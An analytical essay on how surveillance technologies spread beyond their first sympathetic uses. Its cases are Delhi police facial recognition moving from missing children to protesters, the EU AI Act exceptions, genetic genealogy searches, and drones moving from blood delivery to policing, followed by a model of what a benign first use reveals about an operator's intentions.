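Even a search for one child requires the software to make a face template of every passer-by, because it cannot rule anyone out without one.

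### A missing girl and a court-ordered trial

Sheela Haldar was 13 when she disappeared in Delhi in July 2014. Her father petitioned the High Court in May 2017. In its order of 28 November 2018, *Sadhan Haldar Versus The State NCT of Delhi & Ors* (2018), the court criticised the police for failing to find her and widened the case to cover all the city's missing children.

Judges had been asking about facial recognition for some time, although that order does not mention it. According to Manupatra's *Delhi HC Slams Police Over Missing Children* (2017), the court asked in February 2017 what had happened to software for matching photographs of lost children. In early 2018 two other High Court judges, also hearing a case about missing children, told the police to begin a two-week trial of such software by 20 February. The central government was developing its own software but had no completion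 date, and the judges did not want to wait for a perfect system.

Deccan Herald reports that the company Vision Box offered its software free for a year, through a children's charity, on condition that the police used it only to trace missing children. On 28 March 2018 the police then bought two units of a system made by another company, Innefu Labs, for about $120,000, with no such limit on its use. Pulitzer Center's *Looking Back at the Camera* (2025) describes the tender documents, which listed two purposes: matching missing people with unidentified people who had been found, and comparing photographs from criminal investigations with police files on criminals.

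The police already planned to use the system in criminal investigations when they bought the equipment, although many accounts treat that use as a later departure from its original purpose.

In the April 2018 trial, the police ran photographs of about 45,000 children living in children's homes through the software, and within four days it had recognised 2,930 of them as missing. A spokesperson for India's child-rights commission told reporters that if such software reunited children with their families, "nothing can be better than this", according to Identity Week. At the time, officers were still trying to return the matched children to their families. It is unclear whose software made the matches. The court had ordered a test of Vision Box's product, but Innefu says its own product identified 3,000 missing children in its first four days.

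Later statements in court were much less encouraging. That August, in a case about missing women, a lawyer for the police told judges that the software was "not good" and that "there is only two per cent match". NDTV's *2 Percent Accuracy In Delhi Police Facial Recognition Software, Court Told* (2018) reported this as an accuracy rate, and many others have repeated it. But the remark does not establish that 98% of the matches were wrong, because the lawyer may have meant that only 2% of searches produced a match. That could happen if most of the missing people were not in the photographs that the police searched.

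In January 2019 the judges in the Haldar case said the software had "not borne any results". They had heard that it had not helped solve a single missing-child case, and that 5,160 of the 19,916 children who had gone missing in Delhi over three years remained untraced, India TV reported. In August a government lawyer alleged that the software sometimes matched missing boys with girls, and the court told the police to find out whether a better version existed, according to Manupatra's *Delhi High Court Directs Delhi Police to Upgrade Facial Recognition Software* (2019).

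These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2,930 matches. Perhaps few of the matches proved correct, or most of the children came from outside Delhi and did not count towards the police's cases there. Whatever the explanation, Delhi does not fit the pathway in which a good operating record reassures the authorities, because by the summer of 2019 the judges most interested in using the software to find missing children had concluded that it was failing to do so.

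The software may have been better suited to criminal investigation than to finding missing children. Children's faces change quickly as they grow, and Sheela would have been 17 by the time of the 2018 order. Adults in police files are usually easier to match.

### From parades to political rallies

The public had little time to get used to facial recognition as a way to find missing children before the police used it for other purposes. The Wire reported in December 2019, citing the *Indian Express*, that the police had already used the software at two Independence Day parades and one Republic Day parade. They had bought it in March 2018, so the first of these parades must have been in August 2018, less than five months later.

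The next known use was at a rally for Prime Minister Narendra Modi on 22 December 2019, during nationwide protests against a new citizenship law. People entering the rally passed through metal detector gates, where a camera sent pictures of their faces to a control room. Within five seconds, the software compared the pictures with a list that reportedly included "select protesters", whose faces the police had extracted from footage of earlier demonstrations. The aim was to keep out people who might shout slogans or raise banners.

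*Privacy fears as Indian police use facial recognition at Modi rally* (Chandran, 2019) reports that a police spokesman confirmed the system's use at the rally. The evidence for the list of protesters is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources. But when the *Indian Express* asked about the list, a spokesman did not deny that it existed. He said that the police revised such datasets periodically and did not profile people by race or religion.

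After riots in north-east Delhi in February 2020, the home minister told parliament that facial recognition had identified 1,922 perpetrators. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, had already asked the police what legal authority they had for using the technology. The police replied on 20 February, citing the Haldar case and saying that they were using the software to match faces for police investigations. Project Panoptic's *Delhi Police*, part of the foundation's work on facial recognition, calls this "a clear instance of function creep", because the court had authorised the technology only for finding missing children.

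The tender documents complicate that description because they show that the police bought the system for two purposes. The police then cited a court's concern about one purpose as authority for both, much as the Swedish government used its old surveillance law. Screening protesters with the software is a clearer case of creep, since it appeared in neither the court's proceedings nor the stated purposes of the purchase.

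An internal police order authorised the use of facial recognition to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals" only in June 2022, according to The News Minute's *Explained*. The practice therefore began before it was formally allowed, as with Danish police and burglars' DNA. In Denmark, however, parliament eventually changed the law, whereas the Delhi police wrote the rule themselves.

The police also disclosed in 2022 that they treated a similarity score above 80% as a positive match. When a match scored lower, they looked for other evidence to support it. A score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that the match is correct. The threshold may be too low. In a 2018 test at the same setting, Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with police mugshots. Amazon replied that 80% was acceptable for pictures of hot dogs or chairs but not for identifying people,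 according to Mahitiadhikar (2022). However, scores from different products are not directly comparable.

### The protest at Jantar Mantar

In the summer of 2026, students angry about leaked exam papers occupied Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi. The police put four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits and said they were looking only for people with criminal backgrounds who might exploit the protest (Mehrotra, 2026, *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site*).

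According to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, the police told the Supreme Court that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July and did not create profiles of everyone else. At the start of September, the court quashed the criminal cases arising from the students' protests but allowed the government to proceed against those 2,873 people. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) later reported that at least 25 of them had been in jail at the time.

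According to Civilsdaily, those 25 came from a check of 205 people, so the error rate in that group was at least 12%. The real rate could be higher, because the check would catch a mistake only if the person was in prison. But the 205 may not be typical of everyone the system flagged. The police say they don't act on a match until officers have verified it.

Much of the equipment used at the protest was newer than the system bought to find lost children. According to Brut's *Why Is Delhi Police Using AI Surveillance At The Jantar Mantar Protest?*, the vans that scanned the crowd dated from preparations for the 2023 G20 summit. *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, a legal challenge by a member of parliament, Rahim (2026), adds that officers wore smart glasses from another supplier. The low cost of reusing equipment therefore helps to explain what happened between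 2018 and 2020 more than what happened in 2026. By then the police had larger databases and years of experience, and India still had no law specifically governing facial recognition.

The Delhi police would probably have acquired the technology without the court case about missing children. Two units for $120,000 is not a large purchase for a big-city force. By January 2020, police in Punjab were using facial recognition to investigate crimes and police in Chennai were using it to pick out suspicious-looking people, according to Marda (2020), in *View*. A court case in Delhi cannot explain adoption in those places. The case may have led the Delhi police to buy the technology sooner, and it certainly gave them a reason to cite for the purchase.

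There is little evidence about whether the public became more tolerant of facial recognition. In early 2020 some protesters hid their faces with masks and handkerchiefs. DW reported that the government had not acknowledged using the technology on protesters until a newspaper revealed it, so the public could hardly have approved that use in advance. In 2026 protesters objected again and several people went to court. But a commuter whose station scans faces told The Reporters' Collective, for *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India*, that people who had nothing to do with crime had nothing to fear. Practice clearly changed, and permission followed to some extent, but these accounts don't establish a trend in public opinion, and nobody seems to have polled the same population before and after.

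### Missing persons in the EU's AI Act

European law also gives missing people a special place. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act generally prohibits police from using real-time facial recognition, or other remote biometric identification, in public places. The prohibition has applied since February 2025 and has three exceptions:

- targeted searches for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and searches for missing persons;
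- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying suspects in 16 categories of crime, including murder, rape, armed robbery, drug trafficking and environmental crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The exceptions take effect in a country only once it passes its own law allowing such use, and that law can be stricter than the Act. According to The News Minute, Sweden's law, for example, covers serious crimes, terrorism and missing persons, and requires a prosecutor's prior approval.

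Under the Act, the police can use the technology only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, and they must limit the time, the area and the people sought. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency the police can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if their request is refused they must stop and delete the results. A match alone cannot justify a decision that harms someone.

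The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, already had three exceptions. The first was for finding potential victims of crime, "including missing children". The EU's data protection authorities called for a complete ban on automated recognition of people in public, partly because the police would have to process huge numbers of faces to find a few people. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, warned, much as Volokh did about street cameras, that exceptions would give governments a reason to install the equipment.

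National governments wanted the exceptions for security reasons. In June 2023 the European Parliament rejected a centre-right amendment that would have permitted searches for missing people, among other uses, and voted for a ban with no exceptions. In the final negotiations that December, the governments got most of what they wanted and accepted tighter conditions in return.

Negotiators widened the exception for missing children to cover all missing persons, but narrowed the one for criminal suspects from 32 categories of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years to 16 categories with a maximum of at least four. The shorter list of crimes suggests that sympathy for missing children did not make negotiators more relaxed about policing in general. Concern for missing children may still have made it harder to insist on a total ban, and once there was one exception, others were easier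 to defend. The public record of the negotiations is not enough to tell whether this happened, because terrorism was an equally powerful argument for exceptions.

The Act makes reuse harder by requiring a new authorisation each time, but it does not stop police from installing cameras. Its strictest rules apply only to real-time use. Separate, looser rules cover searches of recorded footage after an event, although police in Delhi used such searches to identify many of the people they accused of rioting.

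### Family trees and the Golden State Killer

Genetic genealogy is a second test of whether a database gets put to new uses. It has the advantage that researchers asked people about different uses early on. Millions of people have taken consumer DNA tests, and some upload the results to websites to find relatives. Investigators can upload crime scene DNA to the same websites. Even a match with a third cousin can help, because a genealogist can build family trees from several distant relatives and look for a person who belongs in all of them.

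The genealogist Barbara Rae-Venter had used the method to identify a woman who had been abducted as a small child and later abandoned by her abductor. She then helped look for the Golden State Killer, who murdered and raped people across California in the 1970s and 1980s. In April 2018 the police arrested Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer who later pleaded guilty to 13 murders. The search relied partly on GEDmatch, a free genealogy website whose owners had not known about the search.

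Soon after the arrest, Christi Guerrini and colleagues surveyed 1,587 Americans for a paper in *PLOS Biology* (2018). About 80% supported police searches and similar methods for identifying violent criminals, and 77% for identifying missing people. Only 39% supported them for nonviolent crimes, so the case had not led most people to favour searches for every crime. The survey had no baseline from before the arrest, so it cannot show whether the case made people more favourable.

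GEDmatch told its users in May 2018 that police could search the site to solve murders and sexual assaults or to identify human remains. It then made an exception for Utah detectives investigating an attack on a 71-year-old woman, who was choked unconscious while practising the organ in a church. She survived, so the crime was not one of those the site had listed. The search led to the arrest of a 17-year-old.

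When BuzzFeed News reported the exception in May 2019, many users and genealogists objected that GEDmatch had broken its own rules. Having a very sympathetic victim did not protect the site from criticism. Within days it excluded everyone from police searches unless they opted in, and it widened the crimes that police could investigate to include robbery and aggravated assault. The opt-in rule immediately made more than a million profiles unavailable to detectives, and by November only about 185,000 users had opted in.

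GEDmatch's response was therefore partly creep and partly what Marx calls "constriction", because the police could investigate more kinds of crime, but with far fewer people's DNA. In 2021, the site also allowed comparisons between unidentified human remains and the profiles of users who had opted out of criminal searches. Sympathy for families looking for missing relatives probably helped to justify this, but the opt-in rule for criminal cases stayed in place.

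Many people leave default settings alone, so the low number who opted in is not a good measure of opposition. The outcome depended heavily on who controlled the database. GEDmatch needed volunteers to keep uploading their DNA and could lose them, whereas the Delhi police had no comparable reason to worry about the people in their files.

### What people accept facial recognition for

Polls also find that public acceptance of facial recognition varies widely with its purpose. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed about 4,100 adults in 2019, and the Pew Research Center surveyed about 4,300 Americans the same year.

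| Survey | Use of facial recognition | Share who supported or accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, Britain | Police criminal investigations | 70% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, Britain | Tracking shoppers in supermarkets | 7% |
| Pew, United States | Police assessing security threats in public places | 59% |
| Pew, United States | Employers tracking attendance | 30% |
| Pew, United States | Advertisers measuring reactions to public displays | 15% |

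Facial recognition had been unlocking phones for two years by then, but people were still not relaxed about its use in shops. In the British survey, 55% of respondents also wanted the government to restrict police use to specific circumstances.

The gap between finding missing people and catching criminals looks much smaller, at least when the crime is serious. In the genealogy survey there was almost none for violent crime. When Pew asked Americans in 2021 what would happen if police used facial recognition widely, 78% thought police would find more missing people and 74% thought police would solve crimes more quickly. But only 46% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 27% thought it would be bad and the rest were unsure.

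These polls weaken the idea that police need the example of missing children to make facial recognition acceptable, because catching murderers is already a sympathetic use. Public support is much less certain for minor crimes, and it may be weaker still for identifying protesters, which the polls did not ask about.

### The case for wider police use

London has some of the most favourable figures for live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police reported that the technology had led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them involving violence against women and girls. It said the cameras had scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. The force also cited a survey in which 85% of respondents supported using the technology to find serious criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk of harming themselves.

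These figures suggest that a carefully run system can make few mistakes relative to the number of people it scans. They do not show how many of the same people the police would have caught without it, or what else officers could have done with the time. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, though ten is too few to measure a disparity precisely. The force also chooses where to put the cameras, so it may scan some groups more often.

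In The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*, a senior Delhi police officer called facial recognition a "game-changer" for finding wanted people, including those in hiding. A few years earlier, other Delhi officers had told The Hindu that their software could "marginally narrow down suspects at best".

The Delhi numbers also mostly count identifications rather than convictions. An inspector investigating the murder of a policeman during the 2020 riots said his team had identified all the accused using facial recognition and image-enhancement software. Some of the accused then spent years in jail without trial, according to the Pulitzer Center. Even a correct match might show only that someone was in the crowd, not that they took part in the killing.

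### Police rules in Britain and the United States

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over where to use it and whom to put on the watchlist. That discretion is also what makes the technology so easy to reuse. The ruling did not ban the technology, and police forces responded by writing more detailed policies.

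Police in England and Wales still had no dedicated statute on facial recognition in December 2025, when the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework. They relied on their common-law powers, within limits set by data protection, human rights and equality law. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, the government announced that it would increase the number of facial recognition vans from ten to fifty.

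The United States has no comprehensive federal law on police facial recognition. San Francisco banned its police from using the technology in 2019, and several other cities followed. More than a dozen states have set limits. Maryland, for instance, restricts police use mainly to serious crimes and does not let police arrest someone based on a match alone. Detroit accepted similar limits on arrests in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested for stealing watches.

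New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020, but rising murders led the city to allow it for violent crimes in 2022. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network for two years, although the city's rules allowed only searches for specific suspects. Some of the resulting arrests were for nonviolent offences. Because someone else had paid for the cameras, police could easily go further than the city had allowed.

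## Drones, from war to medical delivery and policing

Drones, like nuclear energy, first became famous as weapons. The United States began firing missiles from Predator drones in 2001, fifteen years before drones started making regular blood deliveries to hospitals. If people judge a technology mainly by its first use, civilian drones should have met strong resistance, and an appealing use such as blood delivery should have reduced that resistance.

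### Plans for a better image

Between 2009 and 2012 the European Commission consulted officials, companies and military representatives about opening ordinary airspace to civilian drones. Philip Boucher, who worked at the Commission's research centre, studied the resulting documents in *Domesticating the Drone* (2014). He found that the people consulted wanted a civilian market partly because it would help the armed forces. According to the report of one hearing with 49 experts, military sales alone would not recover the cost of developing the aircraft. Civilian sales could help cover that cost, and the armed forces could adopt civilian inventions.

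When planners considered public opinion, they treated drones' military connection as a problem. In 2013 a steering group wrote that citizens saw drones as "killing machines" and proposed to "give to the citizens a different vision". It advised the industry to stress humanitarian work and testing the air for toxins, not only military and security uses.

This plan relied on people generalising from one kind of drone to another. Yet the steering group also expected the public to distinguish uses that served a "greater good", such as firefighting, from those with little benefit to the community. The more carefully people distinguish between uses, the less rescue drones can improve the reputation of police drones.

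Some companies also tried to avoid the word "drone", although the name made little difference in the experiment by PytlikZillig and colleagues. One chief executive begged a journalist not to use it, and the journalist quoted the plea in the article's first line. Boucher argues that such efforts draw attention both to the military connection and to the attempt to hide it.

More broadly, he complained that nobody had consulted the public. The steering group had not tested whether Europeans really thought of drones as killing machines, or whether this view made them oppose civilian drones.

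### Discussion groups in Manchester and Milan

Boucher examined these assumptions in *‘You Wouldn’t have Your Granny Using Them’* (2015). He held three discussion groups in Manchester and one in Milan, each with around eight people. Recruiters looked for a mix of ages and social backgrounds and did not reveal the subject in advance. In each two-hour session, participants first gave their impressions of civilian drones, then discussed short texts, pictures and videos about the drones' uses, economic promise, military connections and cameras.

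Participants mentioned military drones only three times while giving their first impressions. Two comments were neutral, and the third was about other people's opposition. Participants more often mentioned Amazon's video of a delivery drone, or a football match that ended in violence after a drone flew a political flag over the pitch.

Participants strongly supported drones for the armed forces, police, border patrols and emergency services. Hobby flying met the most opposition, and many also considered parcel delivery too trivial to justify drones. Participants generally wanted drones to bring a serious benefit to someone other than the operator, and they wanted an operator they could trust.

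Most of these participants therefore already saw policing as a sympathetic use. Their main worry about function creep was that rescue and other worthwhile flights would lead to skies full of parcels and toys. But one participant feared that police would start with serious crimes and end up trying to "control the masses". Another expected the rules to begin "quite tight" and then become lax.

Some people in Manchester, but nobody in Milan, said that street cameras had already taken so much of their privacy that drones would make little difference. Boucher calls this attitude acquiescence rather than acceptance, but it still counts as public tolerance if it stops people from objecting. It also suggests that one surveillance technology can make another easier to put up with, even if people never liked the first.

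Four small groups cannot establish how common these opinions were. The material on military drones also left out the controversy over drone strikes, and Boucher acknowledges that this omission may have made support for military use look stronger than it was. In a 2014 Pew survey, most people in both Britain and Italy disapproved of American drone strikes. The discussion groups suggest that such disapproval need not affect how people judge a police or rescue drone.

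Americans' support for drones also varied by purpose before medical delivery became well known. In a 2012 Monmouth University poll, 80% supported using drones for search and rescue, 67% for tracking down runaway criminals and 23% for issuing speeding tickets. Drones' military origins had not prevented majority support for some police uses. Zipline's blood deliveries could not have caused that support because they began four years later.

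### A town with its own delivery service

Using a service may change people's minds more than hearing about it. In October 2019 Wing, a sister company of Google, began delivering small orders by drone in Christiansburg, Virginia, a town of about 22,000 people. *When the Drone Is in Your Backyard*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports a survey that Virginia Tech researchers ran there a year later.

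Of the 821 usable responses to the Christiansburg survey, 87% were positive about drone delivery. Positive sentiment had never exceeded 51% in earlier surveys of the general population. Respondents to those surveys had also ranked delivery below uses such as emergency management, whereas 49% of the Christiansburg respondents liked it more than other uses.

The complaints were different too. In a 2019 national survey, 71% of respondents worried about privacy and 68% about safety. In Christiansburg, the most common complaint was noise, which 17% mentioned. The percentages are not directly comparable because the Christiansburg question was open-ended, and people usually name fewer concerns unprompted than when choosing from a list.

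The researchers mailed the survey twice to every home and advertised it on Facebook, but only about 5% of the town's adults responded, and people who enjoyed the service had more reason to reply. If the other 95% were no keener than people in the most favourable earlier survey, the town-wide figure would be about 53%. That is probably too pessimistic, but the survey results don't rule it out. Wing paid for the mailing, the advertising and the incentives.

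Residents were not surveyed before the service began, so they may already have been unusually keen on it. The pandemic had also made contactless delivery more attractive by November 2020. The survey is reasonable evidence that people can like a delivery service that flies over their homes, but weak evidence of how much the experience changed their minds.

This is even weaker evidence of spillover, because Wing mostly delivered ordinary goods and the article does not report what residents thought of police drones. The high ranking of delivery suggests that people liked the service they knew, though they may also have become more accepting of other drones.

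Experience can also turn people against a service. In College Station, Texas, Amazon's drones delivered prescription medicines as well as household goods. Residents complained about the noise, and in 2024 the mayor wrote to the Federal Aviation Administration to oppose an increase in flights. The medical deliveries evidently did not make the noise acceptable to these residents.

### Permission through an operating record

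A regulator can permit more flights without any change in public opinion. It can forbid a risky kind of flight, grant narrow exceptions, collect data on the flights it allows, and then write a general rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, describes its approach as "phased, incremental" in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*.

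The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rule for small drones, Part 107, generally required the pilot or an observer to keep the aircraft in sight. This helps prevent collisions but makes long deliveries impractical. As CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, most commercial operators needed an individual waiver to fly farther.

The length of a safety record matters more than the appeal of the cargo. Suppose each flight hour has the same small, independent chance p of a fatal accident. The chance of n hours without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the risk:

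p ≈ 3/n

American general aviation, which includes most private flying, has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that drones have no higher a rate would take about 300,000 flight hours without a fatal accident. Hours spent delivering food count as much toward that total as hours spent delivering blood, provided that the aircraft, the air traffic and the number of people below are similar.

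Zipline, a Californian company, began delivering blood in Rwanda in October 2016. Each drone took off by catapult from a depot, flew to a hospital, dropped its package by parachute and returned. In a 2022 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues examined 12,733 orders delivered between 2017 and 2019. The average delivery took about 50 minutes, at least 79 minutes less than they estimated for delivery by road. A year after drone deliveries began, about two-thirds fewer units of blood were expiring.

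These flights were a good test of the aircraft's reliability, but they were less useful for judging how well drones would avoid other aircraft in the United States, because Rwanda has far less low-altitude traffic.

Zipline began regular deliveries in the United States during the pandemic. In May 2020, the FAA granted a temporary waiver that let Zipline and the hospital group Novant Health fly protective equipment to medical staff in North Carolina. The emergency probably made the waiver easier to justify, but the FAA had already allowed other uses. In 2016, it gave some of its first waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight to PrecisionHawk, a company known for surveying farms. Wing's service in Christiansburg also started before the pandemic.

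The exceptions then grew broader. In 2023 Zipline, UPS and two other firms sought permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. An FAA spokesperson said any approvals would require the companies to report data for the agency to analyse, according to FreightWaves' *FAA eyes beyond-visual-line-of-sight approvals for 4 major firms*. The FAA approved all four requests later that year. By July 2024 Zipline was also asking to fly in low or zero visibility, according to an FAA notice (2024).

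Zipline's cargo changed as well. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* reports that the company passed one million deliveries worldwide by April 2024. Its American customers now include restaurants and shops as well as hospitals. Zipline used what it had learned about running a delivery service to expand from blood to takeaway food, and this expansion did not depend on diners feeling sympathy for Rwandan patients.

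### Medicine in the case for a general rule

In 2021 the FAA asked a committee of more than 90 participants, including companies, pilots' associations and privacy groups, how to make drone flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. Its recommendations, in the FAA's *UAS BVLOS ARC FINAL REPORT* (2022), relied on the safety record of drones in general. The chairs wrote that flights under three sets of American rules had caused no deaths and only one serious injury. They did not give the number of flights alongside those figures, so readers cannot calculate an accident rate from them.

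The committee also advised regulators to judge a flight by its risks, because its purpose was a "poor proxy" for its danger. On this view, medical flights deserve no special treatment in the safety assessment, and their safety record can support permission for any similar flight.

The committee gave medicine a larger role in its account of the benefits. The report's first paragraph mentions "life-saving medicines", and the committee wanted the FAA to weigh such benefits against any added risk. It also predicted that public tolerance would change as people saw what drones could do, which is close to the spillover hypothesis.

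The committee cited Rwanda as evidence about noise. It pointed out that drones there made at most a few hundred flights a day over any one point, well below the levels at which the FAA had calculated that noise would become significant (3,686 a day in one earlier rule and more than 25,000 in another). Many of the flights in Rwanda carried medical supplies, but the argument did not depend on what they carried.

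In 2024, Congress ordered the FAA to write a general rule. When the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, announced the proposal, known as Part 108, in August 2025, his first example was "drones delivering medicine". The FAA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Proposed Rule* (2025) also mentions farming, energy production and film-making, and Duffy said the rule would keep the United States ahead of China. Medical flights were a prominent example of the benefits and part of the general safety record, but these documents do not present them as the main proof of safety.

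A good record did not guarantee that a company could keep operating as before. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups criticised the proposal for not giving companies a clear way to move from existing waivers to the new rule. Wing, which said it had made more than 110,000 deliveries in the United States in the previous 90 days, insisted in *A rule for the future* that approved operations must be able to continue.

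The most disputed part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to yield to drones under certain conditions. Exceptions would apply near airports and over the most densely populated areas, among other places. Pilots worried about collisions would have the same concern whether or not a drone was carrying medicine.

The FAA reopened comments on this issue in January 2026. It then missed the 1 February deadline set by an executive order, according to DroneXL (2026). In July it sent a final rule to the White House for review. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

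The FAA is still gathering evidence through a new test programme for drone flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*). Even under a general rule, companies may therefore still seek exceptions for harder kinds of flight.

### Police drones

American police were interested in drones well before Zipline existed. Seattle's police bought two small ones in 2010, but the mayor cancelled the programme in 2013 after public protests. That year Virginia suspended most police use of drones for two years, with exceptions for finding missing people, and several other states began to require warrants.

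Drones' military image may have contributed to this resistance, since drone strikes were often in the news at the time. But people had reasons to object to police surveillance even if they had never heard of a drone strike. The early resistance is consistent with military use having made people somewhat less accepting of police drones, but it does not show how large that effect was.

In October 2018 the police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls, in what became known as a "drone as first responder" programme. When a call comes in, a pilot launches a drone from a rooftop. The drone sends live video to officers on their way and often arrives before they do. Sometimes the video shows that no officers are needed, which saves their time and avoids a possibly dangerous encounter.

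Chula Vista's police drone project started under a federal pilot programme that also included medical deliveries in North Carolina. The two projects therefore ran at about the same time, and neither had to wait for the other to set a precedent.

Police also obtained exceptions. In August 2020 the FAA gave Chula Vista's police a "tactical" waiver for emergencies, which let a pilot briefly lose sight of a drone that stayed low and within 1,500 feet. The agency later offered similar waivers to other emergency services, and in 2025 it simplified approvals for first-responder programmes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the FAA had granted about 1,400 waivers for such programmes since 2018, roughly 400 of them soon after the change.

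Police also had their own legal precedents. In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that officers did not need a warrant to look into a greenhouse from a helicopter 400 feet up. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling applies to drones, which are cheaper and can watch more often. But police could still compare drones to helicopters without mentioning blood deliveries.

Police could also point to sympathetic uses of their own, such as finding missing children, helping people trapped in fires and protecting officers from danger, so they didn't need to rely on sympathy for medical delivery. Some manufacturers also advertise police drones that can deliver a defibrillator or naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, so the same drone can serve both a sympathetic use and a contested one.

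However, a health purpose does not always win people over. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, police in Westport, Connecticut, announced a trial of drones meant to detect fever and coughing from the air. They dropped the plan within days after residents and civil liberties groups objected to the surveillance.

The main objection to first-responder drones is that they can film many people who have nothing to do with the call. *WIRED* analysed nearly 10,000 Chula Vista flights in 2024 and found that people in poorer neighbourhoods were more exposed to the drones. The police replied that they sent drones where people called for help. About one flight in ten had no stated purpose, and *WIRED* could not match these flights to emergency calls. Some of these gaps may reflect poor records rather than improper flights, but outsiders cannot easily tell which.

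Residents may also struggle to see the footage. Chula Vista's police publish maps of their drone flights, but they refused to release a month of videos to a local newspaper publisher, arguing that all of them were investigative records. In 2023 a California appeals court ruled that the police could not withhold every video on that basis.

In 2013 Illinois generally required police to get a warrant for drone surveillance. After a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park in 2022, legislators allowed police to monitor certain public events with drones and banned weapons on police drones. The shooting explains the looser surveillance rules much better than growing familiarity with medical delivery does.

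A general rule could still connect the two branches, because safe deliveries may help persuade the FAA to permit more flights of all kinds. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford listed public safety among the uses he expected Part 108 to support. Yet Jason Day, who writes about public safety for the trade site Autonomy Global, reports that many emergency services think the proposal focuses too much on commercial delivery. He warns that without money for new equipment, many of their drones could remain invisible to the traffic systems the rule would promote.

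## How to tell persuasion from ordinary caution

An operator that starts with a benign use may be trying to win acceptance for later ones, as Possony and Strauss hoped to do with the peaceful atom. It may also have more ordinary reasons to start there. The sickest patients often have the most to gain from a risky treatment, which helps explain why gene therapy began with ADA deficiency. A benign use may be the safest place to learn, because mistakes do less harm. Or someone may be willing to pay for it, as Rwanda's government was for Zipline's blood deliveries.

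Some pathways to later acceptance, such as reusing installed cameras, work regardless of the operator's motive. But the motive helps predict what the operator will try next, and it matters to people who agreed to the first use without knowing about the others.

### What a benign start reveals

Suppose there are two kinds of operator. Restrained operators intend to keep to the benign use, while expansive ones intend to move on to contested uses when they can. An observer who knows nothing else thinks an operator is equally likely to be either. Restrained operators start with the benign use 90% of the time, and expansive ones do so with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an operator who starts with the benign use is restrained is

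(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q) = 0.9 / (0.9 + q)

| Chance that an expansive operator starts with the benign use (q) | Chance of restraint after a benign start |
|---|---|
| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 95% | 49% |

A benign first use is reassuring if expansive operators rarely start with one. If 80% of them do, it raises the chance of restraint only from 50% to 53%. The true figure is probably often high, because expansive operators also want a first use that is safe, popular and easy to get approved. If they want this even more than restrained operators do, a benign start slightly lowers the chance of restraint.

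Later trouble-free months add almost no evidence of restraint, because an expansive operator that has chosen a benign start will normally stick to it until the next use is ready. If q is 80% and an observer treats each of ten trouble-free months as new evidence of the same strength, the observer will wrongly conclude that the chance of restraint has risen to 76%.

Every drone flight is a new test of the aircraft, so people can learn a lot about technical safety from a first use but little about intentions. The same is true of staged AI releases.

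Operators reveal more about their intentions when they have a real opportunity to go further. GEDmatch, for example, made an exception to its rules when detectives asked for one. A company that turns down a lucrative contract for a contested use gives better evidence of restraint than one that has never received an offer.

### Evidence about motives

One test is whether the operator would have made the same choice if the public could never hear about it. A surgeon who chose the first patients to limit harm would still choose them, while one who wanted patients with an appealing story might choose differently.

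| Reason for starting with a use | What planners would probably discuss | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| To win acceptance | Publicity, likely opponents, attitudes to the next use | They made no effort to publicise the first use |
| Greatest need | Prognosis, lack of other treatments | They passed over needier people for more appealing ones |
| Safest place to learn | Failure rates, possible harm, conditions for moving on | They rejected a safer trial that would have taught them as much |
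| Someone will pay | Contracts, budgets, expected sales | They rejected a more profitable use that was ready |

Internal documents are the most direct evidence if they record why the operator introduced one use before another. Plans made before launch to add a later use are less conclusive, because they show only that the operator expected to expand. A drug company, for example, may plan to treat milder disease later simply because it needs safety data first.

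The uses a company rejected can be better evidence of its motives. If it passed over a safer, more valuable and better-paid use for one that would look good on television, caution and money cannot explain the choice. What the company told the public also matters, since a cautious company usually has less reason to hide its plans. However, secrecy does not prove manipulation, because companies also hide plans from competitors.

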